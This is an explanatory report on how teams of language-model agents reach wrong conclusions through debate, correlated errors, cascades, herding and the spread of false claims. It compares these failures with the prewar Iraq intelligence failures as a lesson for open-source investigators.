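The martingale result depends on a model in which agents tally one another's answers, and each answer counts equally whether it is right or wrong. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, compare this result with a 2025 theorem by Hu and colleagues, in which debate can beat the initial vote.

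In Hu and colleagues' model, an agent treats each answer as evidence about an underlying "concept", roughly the true account of the case. For each possible account, it multiplies together the probabilities of the answers. Suppose two agents propose a link, and each one's reasons are 1.5 times as likely if the link is real as if it is not. Together they favour the link by 2.25 to 1. A third agent then reports that the shared address belongs to a registration agent, which is ten times as likely if there is no link. The combined odds are now about 4.4 to 1 against the link, whereas a simple count of the agents would favour it by two to one.

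The theorem assumes a "correct seed", meaning that at least one agent begins with a response that fits the true account better than any other account. Expected accuracy in the next round is higher when some response strongly fits the true account than when none does. Under some further conditions, the debate's final answer is then more likely to be right than the first vote.

The two theorems do not contradict each other, because they make different assumptions about how a right answer affects the agents that read it. Choi and colleagues assume that it influences them no more than a wrong answer would, while Hu and colleagues assume that it carries evidence favouring the truth. Having a right answer in the group is not enough by itself to change the expected belief, which stays the same in the three-agent example even though at least one agent is right 96% of the time at the start.

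Hu and colleagues' model also assumes that the answers are independent given the true account. If the two agents that proposed the link had read the same news article, multiplying 1.5 by 1.5 would count that article twice.

Experiments partly support both theorems. *When Debate Helps* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-3B gained little from debate over voting, as the martingale result predicts, while the newer Qwen3-4B kept an advantage over several rounds. Debate tended to help more when the first answers included more right answers that the vote missed. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) proves that an agent's belief in the right answer tends to rise if its own critique of the discussion leans towards the truth.

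Choi and colleagues used the answer key to test how much a lean towards right answers could help. Once an agent gave the right answer, they stopped it from changing its answer, which raised accuracy on formal logic after five rounds from 50% to 68%. An investigator has no answer key, but the result shows how many right answers the agents had failed to recognise or keep.

Direct comparisons of debate and voting have given mixed results. Yoa and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on a set of mathematics problems, where one agent scored 80.0%, a vote among seven scored 86.4%, and a debate among three scored 74.8%. With GPT-4.1 mini on the hardest problems, debate scored highest at 86.4%, compared with 84.7% for voting and 79.8% for one agent. Voting may have benefited from using more agents, although debate used more text.

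*Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026) compares a single agent with groups of three to seven agents under several decision rules. On general exam questions, the single agent scored 90.8% and the groups scored 90.8% to 92.6%. On questions about legal contracts, which are closer to an investigator's work, the single agent scored 83.4% and the groups scored 79.8% to 80.6%.

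### Different answers and stated confidence

If debate needs a right answer that agents can recognise, a designer could start the debate with more varied answers or give agents a better way to weigh them. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried both with two small models in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*.

Copies of a model often give the same answer. Five samples from Qwen2.5-7B contained 1.45 different answers on average, and five from Llama 3.1 8B contained 1.92. Drawing ten samples and keeping the five that differed most raised the share of questions with at least one correct initial answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama.

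They trained the models to give each answer a confidence score from 0 to 10 and to use the other models' scores when revising. They also proved that if answers with higher scores are right more often, the expected belief in the right answer tends to rise instead of staying flat. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

| | Vote | Ordinary debate | Varied first answers | Varied answers and confidence |
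|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MMLU | 76.4% | 72.7% | 74.3% | 76.9% |
| Llama, MMLU | 71.1% | 68.0% | 68.7% | 71.3% |
| Qwen, GPQA | 33.5% | 33.9% | 33.4% | 36.1% |
| Llama, GPQA | 29.0% | 31.6% | 32.1% | 35.2% |

Variety alone helped ordinary debate in three of these four comparisons, but much less than the increase in available right answers would suggest. The agents often saw a right answer and did not choose it. Adding confidence helped more, although on the exam questions the final result was barely better than a vote. The varied debates also started from ten samples while the vote used five, so part of the gain may come from the extra samples.

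Both methods carry a risk in a search for hidden links. Asking for more varied proposals will produce more candidate links, and most candidates are false when real links are rare. Giving more weight to confident agents helps only if agents are more confident when they are right. In Mai and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.2 rated links suggested only by timing almost as highly as documented ones. If agents are just as confident about coincidences as about documented links, this weighting won't remove the coincidences, and it may lead the group to discount an agent with doubts.

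### How many independent opinions are ten agents worth?

The Condorcet jury theorem is a well-known justification for voting. If every voter is right more than half the time on a yes-or-no question, and the voters err independently, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. But language models can have correlated errors, meaning they tend to make mistakes on the same cases. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) notes that the guarantee then fails, and Estornell and Liu have proved that voting among models with highly correlated errors can lock in a wrong answer.

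A standard formula shows how much correlation reduces the value of a vote. If *n* agents are equally accurate and the errors of any two have correlation *r*, their votes are worth about as much as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. A correlation of 0 means that one agent's error says nothing about another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always err together. The formula comes from asking how many independent votes would give an average with the same random variation.

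| Correlation of errors | Worth of 10 agents | Worth of 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

When agents' answers have a correlation of 0.5, ten agents are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more agents can never raise this above 2. Discussion can increase the correlation. In the three-agent example, the answers were independent at first, but after one round of discussion their correlation was about 0.08, and the three agents were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. Soffer and colleagues likewise argue that an agent that conforms to the majority's answer adds a vote but no evidence.

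Copies of one model can be highly correlated before any discussion. Hao and colleagues' five copies of GPT-4o all gave the same first answer to 3,852 of the 4,900 questions. The published accuracy figures imply that about one in seven of these unanimous answers was wrong, and that the correlation between two copies was roughly 0.7 to 0.9, depending on how the right answers were distributed across the questions on which the copies disagreed. The five copies were therefore equivalent to about 1.1 to 1.4 independent votes, and voting was only 1.1 percentage points more accurate than a single copy.

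That estimate is for one model on one set of exam questions, using a setting that keeps random variation low. Part of the correlation comes from some questions being harder than others. More random sampling would make the copies differ more, but they would still have the same gaps in their knowledge.

Using different models should help if their weaknesses differ, but they may share many weaknesses because their developers train them on overlapping text. In Hao and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus all adopted a wrong answer more often when it came with a plausible explanation. The models share this weakness, but the result does not show how correlated their errors are. To find out, a team would have to measure how often its models fail together on cases with known answers, preferably cases like those it plans to investigate.

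Whether agents' errors are independent matters a great deal when real links are rare. In the earlier example with 200 names, only 8% of the team's reports were right. Suppose instead that the team reports a link only when two agents find it separately, each with the same error rates as before. If their errors are independent, they agree on about 16 true links and 2 false ones, so 89% of the reports are right. If they always make the same errors, the share stays at 8%.

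Even very different models can make the same mistake when they read the same material. If two unrelated companies share a registration address, for example, any model that reads the company register may find that suspicious. Adding another model may catch a misreading of the register, but it's less likely to reveal that the shared address is a coincidence. A more independent check requires separate evidence, such as bank records or the registration agent's list of clients.

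### Questions without a checkable answer

The experiments on conformity and debate mostly use questions with a known right answer, because researchers need one to count errors. Open-source questions often have no such answer available. A company register may not show who really controls a firm, and people hiding a connection try to leave few records. An agent can check a sum by redoing it, but it may have no way to check a claim about hidden ownership. It then has to rely on how plausible the claim sounds and on what the other agents think.

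In this respect, open-source questions resemble the tasks on which Soffer and colleagues found the most conformity, where models were least reliable on their own. This comparison is an inference, because hard tasks are not always uncheckable. An agent that fails to solve a logic puzzle may still recognise the solution when a peer explains it. On a question about hidden ownership, a peer may offer only another plausible story, so conformity could be higher. Soffer and colleagues also counted only questions that the model had first solved alone, so their rates do not cover cases where no agent knows the answer.

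Discussion can also be more useful on hard questions. Zhu and colleagues found that first answers varied more on harder sets of questions and that debate tended to bring larger gains there. But the options for those questions included the right answer. In the port case, the right answer may be that nobody is behind the companies. If no agent proposes this, the agents can only choose among false links.

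## How does one early error become the conclusion of the whole group?

When agents work one after another and each sees the earlier conclusions, a mistake by the first one or two can determine the group's answer. Later agents follow it, and their agreement makes the mistake look well supported. Economists showed in 1992 that this can happen even among people who reason perfectly. In a 2026 experiment, most language models followed the crowd further than people had in an earlier study, but the task was recommending songs, which has no right answer. How far an error spreads also depends on how many agents there are and which ones see one another's conclusions.

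### How a cascade starts

In an information cascade, later judges follow earlier ones and their own evidence no longer affects the outcome. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide in turn whether to adopt something. Each person has some private evidence, sees what everyone earlier decided but not why, and has no wish to fit in.

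Suppose agents in the port case decide in turn whether two companies share an owner. They start out thinking a link is as likely as not. Each agent reads a different document, which points to the right answer 70% of the time. There is actually no link.

The first agent has only its own document, so it reports whatever the document suggests. The second agent can work out from that report what the first document suggested. If its own document agrees, it reports the same thing. If its own document disagrees, the two documents cancel out and it picks between the two answers at random.

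If the first two agents both report a link, the third agent will too, even if its own document suggests otherwise, because two reports outweigh one document. The fourth agent learns nothing from the third one's report, since the third would have reported a link whatever it had read. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third and also reports a link, as does every agent after it. If the first two reports disagree, they cancel out, and the third agent is in the same position as the first.

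| First two reports | Probability | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Both "no link" | 0.595 | Everyone reports no link |
| Both "link" | 0.195 | Everyone reports a link |
| One of each | 0.210 | The third agent starts afresh |

The probability of 0.195 is the sum of a 0.09 chance that both documents mislead and a 0.105 chance that only the first does and the second agent's coin flip favors the first agent's wrong answer. More than half of the wrong cascades therefore start from one misleading document and a coin flip.

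Because mixed reports only restart the process, the share of cascades that end up wrong is 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or about 25%. This is only slightly better than one agent working alone, which would be wrong 30% of the time. If eleven agents judged separately and took a vote, the majority would be wrong about 8% of the time. The coin flip causes only part of the error, since about 16% of cascades would still be wrong if a tied agent followed its own document instead.

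Bikhchandani and colleagues compared this with a version in which people see each other's evidence as well as their decisions. In that version, contrary evidence accumulates and eventually reverses a wrong start. Agents could share evidence in the same way by passing on documents along with their conclusions, but many workflows pass on only the conclusions. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* examines handoffs where later agents see only the output of earlier ones, and reports that conformity arose often across the workflows tested.

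In theory, cascades are also easy to break, because they rest on so little evidence. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a later review, lists this fragility among the field's main findings. In the example, two reports of a link put the odds in its favour at only about 3 to 1, and the odds stay there however many agents follow. A new document that is ten times as likely to appear if there is no link as if there is one would reverse the conclusion.

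However, this fragility depends on agents knowing that the later reports add nothing. An agent that treated ten matching reports as ten separate findings would put the odds at about 4,800 to 1, and the new document would barely matter.

### Forty-eight unfamiliar songs

In 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published the "Music Lab" experiment, in which people chose songs to download from a list of 48 by unknown bands. Some of them could see how often others had downloaded each song. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), Hashemi, Ji and colleagues repeated the design with 13 language models and 48 newly generated songs.

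Each agent received an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. It looked at the 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. Every recommendation added one to the song's count before the next agent took its turn.

For each model, the researchers ran 17 separate "worlds", with all counts starting at zero. In one world, 1,440 agents chose without seeing any counts. The other 16 had 720 agents each. In eight of these, the counts appeared next to the titles, which were in random order (weak influence). In the other eight, the songs were listed from most to least recommended (strong influence). The same model judged the same songs in every world, so when a song won in one world and failed in another, the difference was mostly due to the order of events.

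The researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the recommendations in each world with counts differed from those in the independent world. It is the sum of *p* × log(*p*/*q*) over all songs, where *p* is a song's share of recommendations in the world with counts and *q* is its share in the independent world. The divergence is zero when the shares are identical. If two songs would each get half of the recommendations independently, a split of 90% to 10% gives a divergence of 0.37.

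The models' average divergence was about nine times the human level under weak influence and four times under strong influence, but individual models varied widely. GPT-5 came close to the human level under strong influence, while the small Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far as people. The eight ordinary models diverged two to three times as far as the five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

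Early choices had a lasting effect. The next table shows two correlations for each population. One is between songs' shares in the worlds with counts and their shares in the independent world. The other is between songs' shares among the first 30 agents and their shares among all later agents in the same world.

| | Independent choices, weak | Independent choices, strong | First 30 agents, weak | First 30 agents, strong |
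|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Average of reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Average of other models | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Under strong influence, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than independent choices did for all 13 models, and almost perfectly for Gemma 3 4B. A high correlation between the first 30 agents' choices and later popularity doesn't prove influence by itself, because agents with the same tastes would also choose alike. The models' independent choices were more concentrated on a few songs than people's were. The gap between this correlation and the one for independent choices is better evidence of influence, and it was 0.60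 among the ordinary models under strong influence.

Cascades among people also tended to correct over time. In 15 of the 16 human worlds with download counts, downloads in the second half of the experiment matched the independent ranking better than downloads in the first half. The average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. Among the models, some worlds moved towards the independent ranking and others away from it, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. Hashemi and colleagues note that the models might correct in a longer run.

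More capable models diverged less. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between divergence and score on a general capability index was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. Newer models may well diverge even less, since the strongest one tested was Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the less susceptible models did not reliably correct themselves either.

The comparison with people is rough. People listened to real songs, chose how many to try and decided whether to download them, while the agents read lyrics, always tried four and made recommendations. Under weak influence, people also saw a grid instead of a list. People favoured songs near the top of a list even when the order was random, and most models hardly did. Part of the human herding under strong influence may therefore come from a habit of starting at the top. If so, the models' response to popularity exceeds people's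 by more than the measured difference. Hashemi and colleagues say a matched experiment with people is needed to settle this.

Songs have no correct ranking, which is the more important limit when applying the study to an investigation. The study measures how far a group moves from what its members would have chosen separately, and those separate choices could be poor. Each population was also made up of copies of one model that exchanged no arguments, so a mixed team that discusses its evidence might behave differently.

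### Why models can resist a wrong majority and still follow the count

Models may have conformed more here than the capable models Soffer and colleagues tested because they had less evidence of their own. Soffer and colleagues found low conformity on questions that the model could answer correctly alone. A model has much less to go on when it must pick four songs from 48 unfamiliar titles, and a count of earlier recommendations may be the most informative thing in the prompt.

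A model can follow a group into error even when the answer is clear. In tests reported in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026), models that always answered correctly alone began to agree with a group that was wrong, according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*.

Feedback is the other obvious difference. In a conformity test, the experimenter fixes the group's answer, whereas each song recommendation changes what the next agent sees. But feedback alone can't explain the result. If each agent copied a random earlier recommendation 10% of the time and otherwise chose for itself, each song's share would settle at what it would be if every agent chose independently. The models must have responded to popularity much more strongly than that.

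Agents also used the counts both to choose which lyrics to read and to decide whether to recommend them. A song that nobody opened could not gain a recommendation. When the researchers let agents open 12 songs instead of four, average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75. An agent team similarly limits what it reads when it decides which leads to follow. If early agents favour one candidate as the owner of the port companies, later ones may never open the records that point to someone else.

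### Errors that spread by contact

In both the cascade model and the song experiment, each agent acts once, in turn. Many agent teams instead exchange messages over several rounds. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) model the spread of false claims through such teams as a contagion. An agent "adopts" a false claim when it states the claim or relies on it, but not when it mentions the claim in order to reject it.

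Let *sᵢ*(*t*) be the probability that agent *i* has adopted the claim by round *t*. The probability in the next round is

*sᵢ*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *δ*) *sᵢ*(*t*) + (1 − *sᵢ*(*t*)) *fᵢ*(*t*).

The first term is the chance that the agent already held the claim and kept it. The decay rate *δ* is the chance that the agent drops the claim in any one round, because it checked the claim, corrected itself or forgot it. The second term is the chance that the agent did not hold the claim but picks it up now. The quantity *fᵢ*(*t*) is 1 minus the product of the terms 1 − *βsⱼ*(*t*) for every agent *j* that agent *i* reads. Here *β* is the chance that an agent adopts the claim from reading one agent that holds it.

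Repetition has a large effect in this model. If *β* is 0.37, an agent adopts the claim 37% of the time after reading it from one colleague and 84% of the time after reading it from four. The formula treats the four messages as separate chances even if all four colleagues copied the claim from the same place.

When few agents hold the claim, the equation becomes simpler, and each round multiplies the spread by roughly 1 − *δ* + *βρ*(*A*). The claim therefore spreads further at first if

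*βρ*(*A*) > *δ*.

*A* is a table with a row and a column for each agent. It has a 1 where the row's agent reads the column's agent, and a 0 elsewhere. *ρ*(*A*), the table's spectral radius, is the factor by which the number of routes for a message grows with each step, on average. If five agents all read one another, each can pass a message to four others, so *ρ*(*A*) is 4. If a coordinator exchanges messages with four workers who don't read each other, the number of routes quadruples every two steps, so *ρ*(*A*) is 2. In a one-way chain, every route ends at the last agent, so *ρ*(*A*) is 0.

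To estimate *β* and *δ*, the researchers followed a random codeword through teams of five for five rounds, with 20 runs for each arrangement.

| Arrangement | *ρ*(*A*) | *β* | *δ* | *βρ*(*A*) | Final share of agents with the codeword |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator and four workers | 2 | 0.67 | 0.000 | 1.34 | 100% |
| Everyone reads everyone | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |

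The chain does not meet the criterion, since 0 is less than 0.005, but the codeword still reached 92% of the agents. The criterion is for growth that can continue indefinitely, which requires a loop through which a claim can return to agents and convince them again. A chain has no loop, so the claim would eventually die out. But with a decay rate of 0.005, an agent drops the claim about once in 200 rounds, and the experiment lasted only five rounds.

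For a one-way chain, a more useful measure is the probability that a claim survives every handoff. If each handoff gets a single chance and *β* is 0.92, a claim that starts with the first of five agents has a 0.92⁴, or 72%, chance of reaching the last. If *β* were 0.5, the chance would be only 6%. The port team would be such a chain if each agent passed its work only to the next one. In a team like that, a low value of *βρ*(*A*) does not mean that an early error is unlikely to reach the last agent.

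The model's close fit to the data is weak support for it, because each curve had only four points and the researchers adjusted two parameters to match them. The codeword also has no meaning, so these values of *β* measure copying rather than persuasion. Xie and colleagues call the criterion a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

The experimenters also measured how far a plausible but false statement spread in teams of three or four agents, built with six popular software frameworks. In five frameworks it reached every agent, and in the sixth, LangChain, it reached 89% of agents on average. Some teams included a reviewer, but this did not stop the spread. Because the experimenters supplied the error, the figures show how far a false statement can spread, not how often a team would produce one.

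How far a false statement spread also depended on where it started. In LangGraph and CrewAI, two frameworks with a coordinator, a false statement reached all the agents if it started with the coordinator, but had an average spread of 10% in LangGraph and 16% in CrewAI if it started with a worker. A mistake in the coordinator's original brief, such as asking who is behind the port companies when nobody is, may therefore do much more harm than a worker's misreading.

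Xie and colleagues argue that errors also become harder to correct over time, because later work builds on them. If so, agent teams would differ from the cascades of economic theory, which are fragile. But the evidence for this claim is weak. When Xie and colleagues intervened at the second, fourth and sixth steps, the error had already affected 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of work, respectively. That count rises almost by definition the later they intervene, and it doesn't show whether late corrections fail more often.

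### Who reads whom

Errors and corrections both spread faster when each agent reads the output of more teammates. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, tested the balance between these effects on a task fairly close to open-source analysis. Teams of seven agents judged 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated true or false in the first half of 2025. The agents received a short background text and could not search for more information.

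Each agent gave a verdict and a confidence score. A formula then combined each agent's verdict with those of its neighbours, the agents it could read, giving more weight to more confident verdicts. The agents repeated this for up to ten rounds. The table shows the results for GPT-4o at the setting that usually worked best, in which an agent's own verdict had three times the weight of a neighbour's with equal confidence.

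| Number of colleagues each agent reads | Accuracy | Rounds until all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 5.1 |
| 3 | 82% | 4.7 |
| 4 | 83% | 4.1 |
| 5 | 84% | 3.5 |
| 6 | 85% | 3.4 |

On this task, groups with more connections agreed faster and were slightly more accurate on average. The gain in accuracy may partly be noise, since the researchers report only that standard errors were below nine percentage points, but GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.3 also did better with six colleagues than with two.

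However, Han and colleagues found that agents made more high-confidence mistakes when they had more connections and gave less weight to their own verdicts. The researchers call these "wrong-but-sure" cascades. These errors are a particular problem in an investigation because an editor who checks only the doubtful findings will miss them.

The main comparisons don't include a vote among seven agents that never communicated, so they can't show whether discussion helped. Even in the setting the researchers call "fully independent", agents read their neighbours' reports in the prompt, although the formula didn't use them.

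In a second arrangement, the other six agents reported to a central agent, which made the decision in a single round. The quality of the central agent mattered most. With GPT-4o in the centre and GPT-3.5 in half of the other positions, accuracy was 82%. With GPT-3.5 in the centre and GPT-4o in half of the other positions, it was 77%. In that team, the GPT-3.5 agents agreed with the central agent 81% of the time and the GPT-4o agents only 69%, even though the GPT-4o agents were right more often. Han and colleagues suggest that a central agent favours reasoning that resembles its own. But the same pattern could also arise if the copies of GPT-3.5 tended to make the same errors.

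### Larger groups

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) used a simple coordination game and found that adding agents does more than speed up agreement. Two agents meet at random and each picks one of two words. They gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings, and the game continues until almost every meeting produces a match. The researchers tested four models on 11 pairs of words. For large groups, they recorded how likely a model was to pick each word after every possible history, then used those probabilities to simulate the games.

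A single GPT-4o agent had almost no preference between the words "White" and "African". In groups, the share of games that ended with every agent saying "African" rose with the number of agents.

| Number of agents | Share of agreements on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

Early luck can lead a small group to either outcome, but it averages out in a large group, where a slight bias in how agents respond to their recent meetings decides the result nearly every time. The group size at which this happened ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words they chose between. Groups could even reverse their members' individual preference. A single Llama 3.1 agent favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". City St George's University, where two of the researchers work, quotes advice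 that developers test a range of group sizes.

People often check a result by running the team again. If a large team has a built-in bias towards one answer, the new run will produce that answer too, and the repetition can look like confirmation.

The song experiment seems to show the opposite, because 720 agents often produced different winners in different worlds. This is probably because each song's count includes every earlier recommendation, so an early lead lasts, while agents in the word game soon forget the first meetings. A team's running list of findings also keeps early entries, so adding agents may not remove the effect of an early mistake.

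The word game also rewarded agents for matching, and neither word was correct. These percentages do not carry over to investigations, which should reward accuracy. But in an investigation too, tests on one agent or a team of three may miss how a bigger team behaves.

### Groups that stay stuck

A group can also hold on to a position that its members would reject if they started afresh. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied groups of 50 agents, using nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw which opinion each of the others currently supported, then stated its own. Agents had no memory of earlier steps.

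Two quantities were enough to describe almost all the results. One is the strength of the pull towards the majority, *c*, and the other is the model's own lean, *h*. If *m* is the share of agents on the first side minus the share on the second, the probability that an agent chooses the first side is

½ [1 + tanh(*c*(*m* + *h*))],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Take *c* = 2 and *h* = 0.2. In an evenly split group, an agent chooses the side it leans towards 69% of the time. If everyone else is on the other side, it does so only 4% of the time. A large group that starts out on the wrong side will then settle with about 94% of its members there, although each of them leans the other way.

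A group can get stuck like this only if the lean is weak compared with the pull of the majority. For *c* = 2, the lean must be below about 0.27, and for *c* = 3, below about 0.43. If *c* is 1 or less, the group always returns to the side its members prefer. The formula predicts that groups could get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, 60% with Gemini and 30% with ChatGPT. To test this, the researchers used 20 pairs for each model and started groups with 95% of the agents on the side they leaned against. The formula correctly predicted which pairs the groups would stay stuck on and which they would recover from.

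Groups of Gemma agents show both outcomes. They always settled on "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels", however large the majority that started with "fossil fuels". Between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they chose the first when they started evenly split, but nearly always stayed with the second when 90% of the agents started with it.

Temporary pressure could also have a lasting effect. On the second pair, the researchers put 35 agents that never changed their answer in with the 50 ordinary ones. The group switched sides and did not switch back after the 35 were gone. On energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

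An agent team could start out leaning toward one answer if it inherits the conclusion of an earlier inquiry, for example from a shared file of findings that every agent reads first. But the agents in this experiment saw only a tally of opinions on contested questions, with no evidence to examine. Contrary facts sharply lowered the ratings in Mai and colleagues' stories, so a stuck group of investigators might recover if one agent found such a fact and the others read it.

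## What went wrong when intelligence agencies agreed on a false picture?

Before the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, the official American view was that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. This was almost entirely wrong, and some American officials had good evidence against it, but their colleagues explained the evidence away or never heard of it. Later inquiries found that analysts had started from a reasonable suspicion, counted one source as several and based new estimates on old ones. Teams of language model agents can make similar mistakes, though partly for different reasons.

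In October 2002, US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment. They stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological and chemical weapons, and with moderate confidence that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and destroyed its chemical and biological stocks at about the same time.

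A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb gave the fullest account of the American errors. Its report, the WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all of their judgements. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) had already found that most of the main judgements overstated the evidence or had no support in it. In Britain, a committee under Lord Butler found similar faults. *Iraq Intelligence 'Seriously Flawed'* (Cordon, 2004) reports that the committee judged the intelligence of March 2002 "insufficiently robust" to justify claims that Iraq was breaching United Nations resolutions on disarmament.

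None of the three inquiries found that anyone had deliberately distorted the intelligence. But the Silberman-Robb commission had no authority to investigate how politicians used it, and the White House refused to show the Senate committee the president's daily briefings.

### One informant who looked like several

An Iraqi code-named "Curveball" appeared in a German refugee centre in 1999, according to the National Security Archive. He claimed to have worked on trucks that Iraq had fitted out to produce biological weapons. German intelligence questioned him and passed the results to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which sent almost 100 reports to other agencies between January 2000 and September 2001.

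The Germans would not let the Americans question him, and nobody in Washington took responsibility for checking him. The DIA branch that circulated his reports saw its job as passing them on, and left analysts to decide whether to believe them. The analysts found his account technically plausible and labelled him "credible", which a politician could easily read as "trustworthy". Meanwhile, the official wording became steadily more certain.

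| Date | Official wording on biological weapons |
|---|---|
| Late 1990s | Iraq could have them |
| December 2000 | "Credible reporting from a single source suggests" production, but the agencies cannot confirm it |
| October 2001 | Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents |
| October 2002 | Iraq "has" them (high confidence) |

The October 2002 estimate attributed its claim about mobile factories to Curveball and three other informants, who had supplied one report each. One of the three withdrew his story in 2003. The DIA had already declared another a fabricator in May 2002, but it did not recall his report or attach the warning to it. Analysts began using the report again two months later, and it reached both the October estimate and Secretary of State Colin Powell's February 2003 speech to the UN. An agent team with a shared file of findings could make the same mistake if it marked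 a source as unreliable without removing the claims that came from it.

Repetition made the evidence look stronger in other ways too. The WMD Commission criticised the president's daily briefings for repeating questionable data under attention-grabbing headlines. Readers usually could not tell whether a series of CIA reports came from one informant or several. A CIA memo cited foreign intelligence services' confidence in Curveball, although at least one of those services had been receiving his reports.

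This is circular reporting, in which a claim comes back by a second route and looks like independent confirmation. It happened again after the invasion. Troops found two trailers that analysts took for the mobile factories Curveball had described. When officials showed him photographs, he recognised some of the components, which seemed to support both the analysts' identification and his story. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that the trailers almost certainly made hydrogen.

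Independent evidence against Curveball's account had been available since 2001. Satellite images showed a wall across the route that he said the trucks used. Analysts set this aside, suggesting that Iraq might have built a temporary wall to deceive them. When the CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall. Travel records also showed that he had been abroad in 1998, when he claimed to have been present at a fatal accident at one of the plants.

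### The aluminium tubes

In 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought they were for gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed. The Department of Energy, which employs the government's main nuclear experts, thought they were more likely casings for small artillery rockets. Iraq had told inspectors in 1996 that it used tubes of exactly the same size and material in such rockets.

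The CIA became more confident because the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which seemed to offer independent specialist confirmation, judged the tubes a poor choice for rockets. But the centre's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket, even though the Department of Energy had published them in August 2001.

In 2002 a CIA officer proposed getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency declined because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. It also tested the tubes without inviting the Department of Energy. A CIA analyst told the Senate Intelligence Committee, "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove".

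Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, and the CIA treated this as a cover story. The CIA's suspicion was reasonable, since Iraq had hidden weapons programmes before. But if an admission would have made the centrifuge theory more likely, a denial could not also count in its favour. The denial had to make the theory less likely, or make no difference if Iraq was certain to deny it whether or not it was true.

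The match with the older rocket deserved much more weight. Suppose an analyst first thought centrifuges were four times as likely as rockets, and such an exact match was ten times as likely if the tubes were for rockets. The match should then have moved the odds to 2.5 to 1 in favour of rockets.

### Estimates built on estimates

The Senate Intelligence Committee calls it "layering" when analysts build an assessment mainly on earlier judgements, with little new evidence. This can be sound if they carry forward the uncertainty in those judgements, but in Iraq's case they often did not.

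The claim that Iraq was making chemical weapons again rested largely on satellite images of a distinctive type of tanker truck. Analysts reasoned in three steps:

1. The trucks at the depots were a sign of chemical weapons.
2. There were so many shipments that the army must already have the weapons.
3. For the army to have them, Iraq must have restarted production within the past year.

If each step has an 80% chance of being right given the one before, the whole chain has only a 51% chance. A reader who sees only the conclusion may assume it is as certain as a single step. In this case, the first step was wrong. A later review of one of the most suspicious sites found ordinary maintenance and supply work.

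The apparent rise in shipments was also doubtful. In March 2002 the United States began photographing suspected weapons sites much more often, including some depots it had not watched regularly before. Analysts who did not know this may have mistaken an increase in photographs for an increase in activity. An agent team could make the same error if it searched one company's records more thoroughly than another's and treated the larger number of matches as suspicious.

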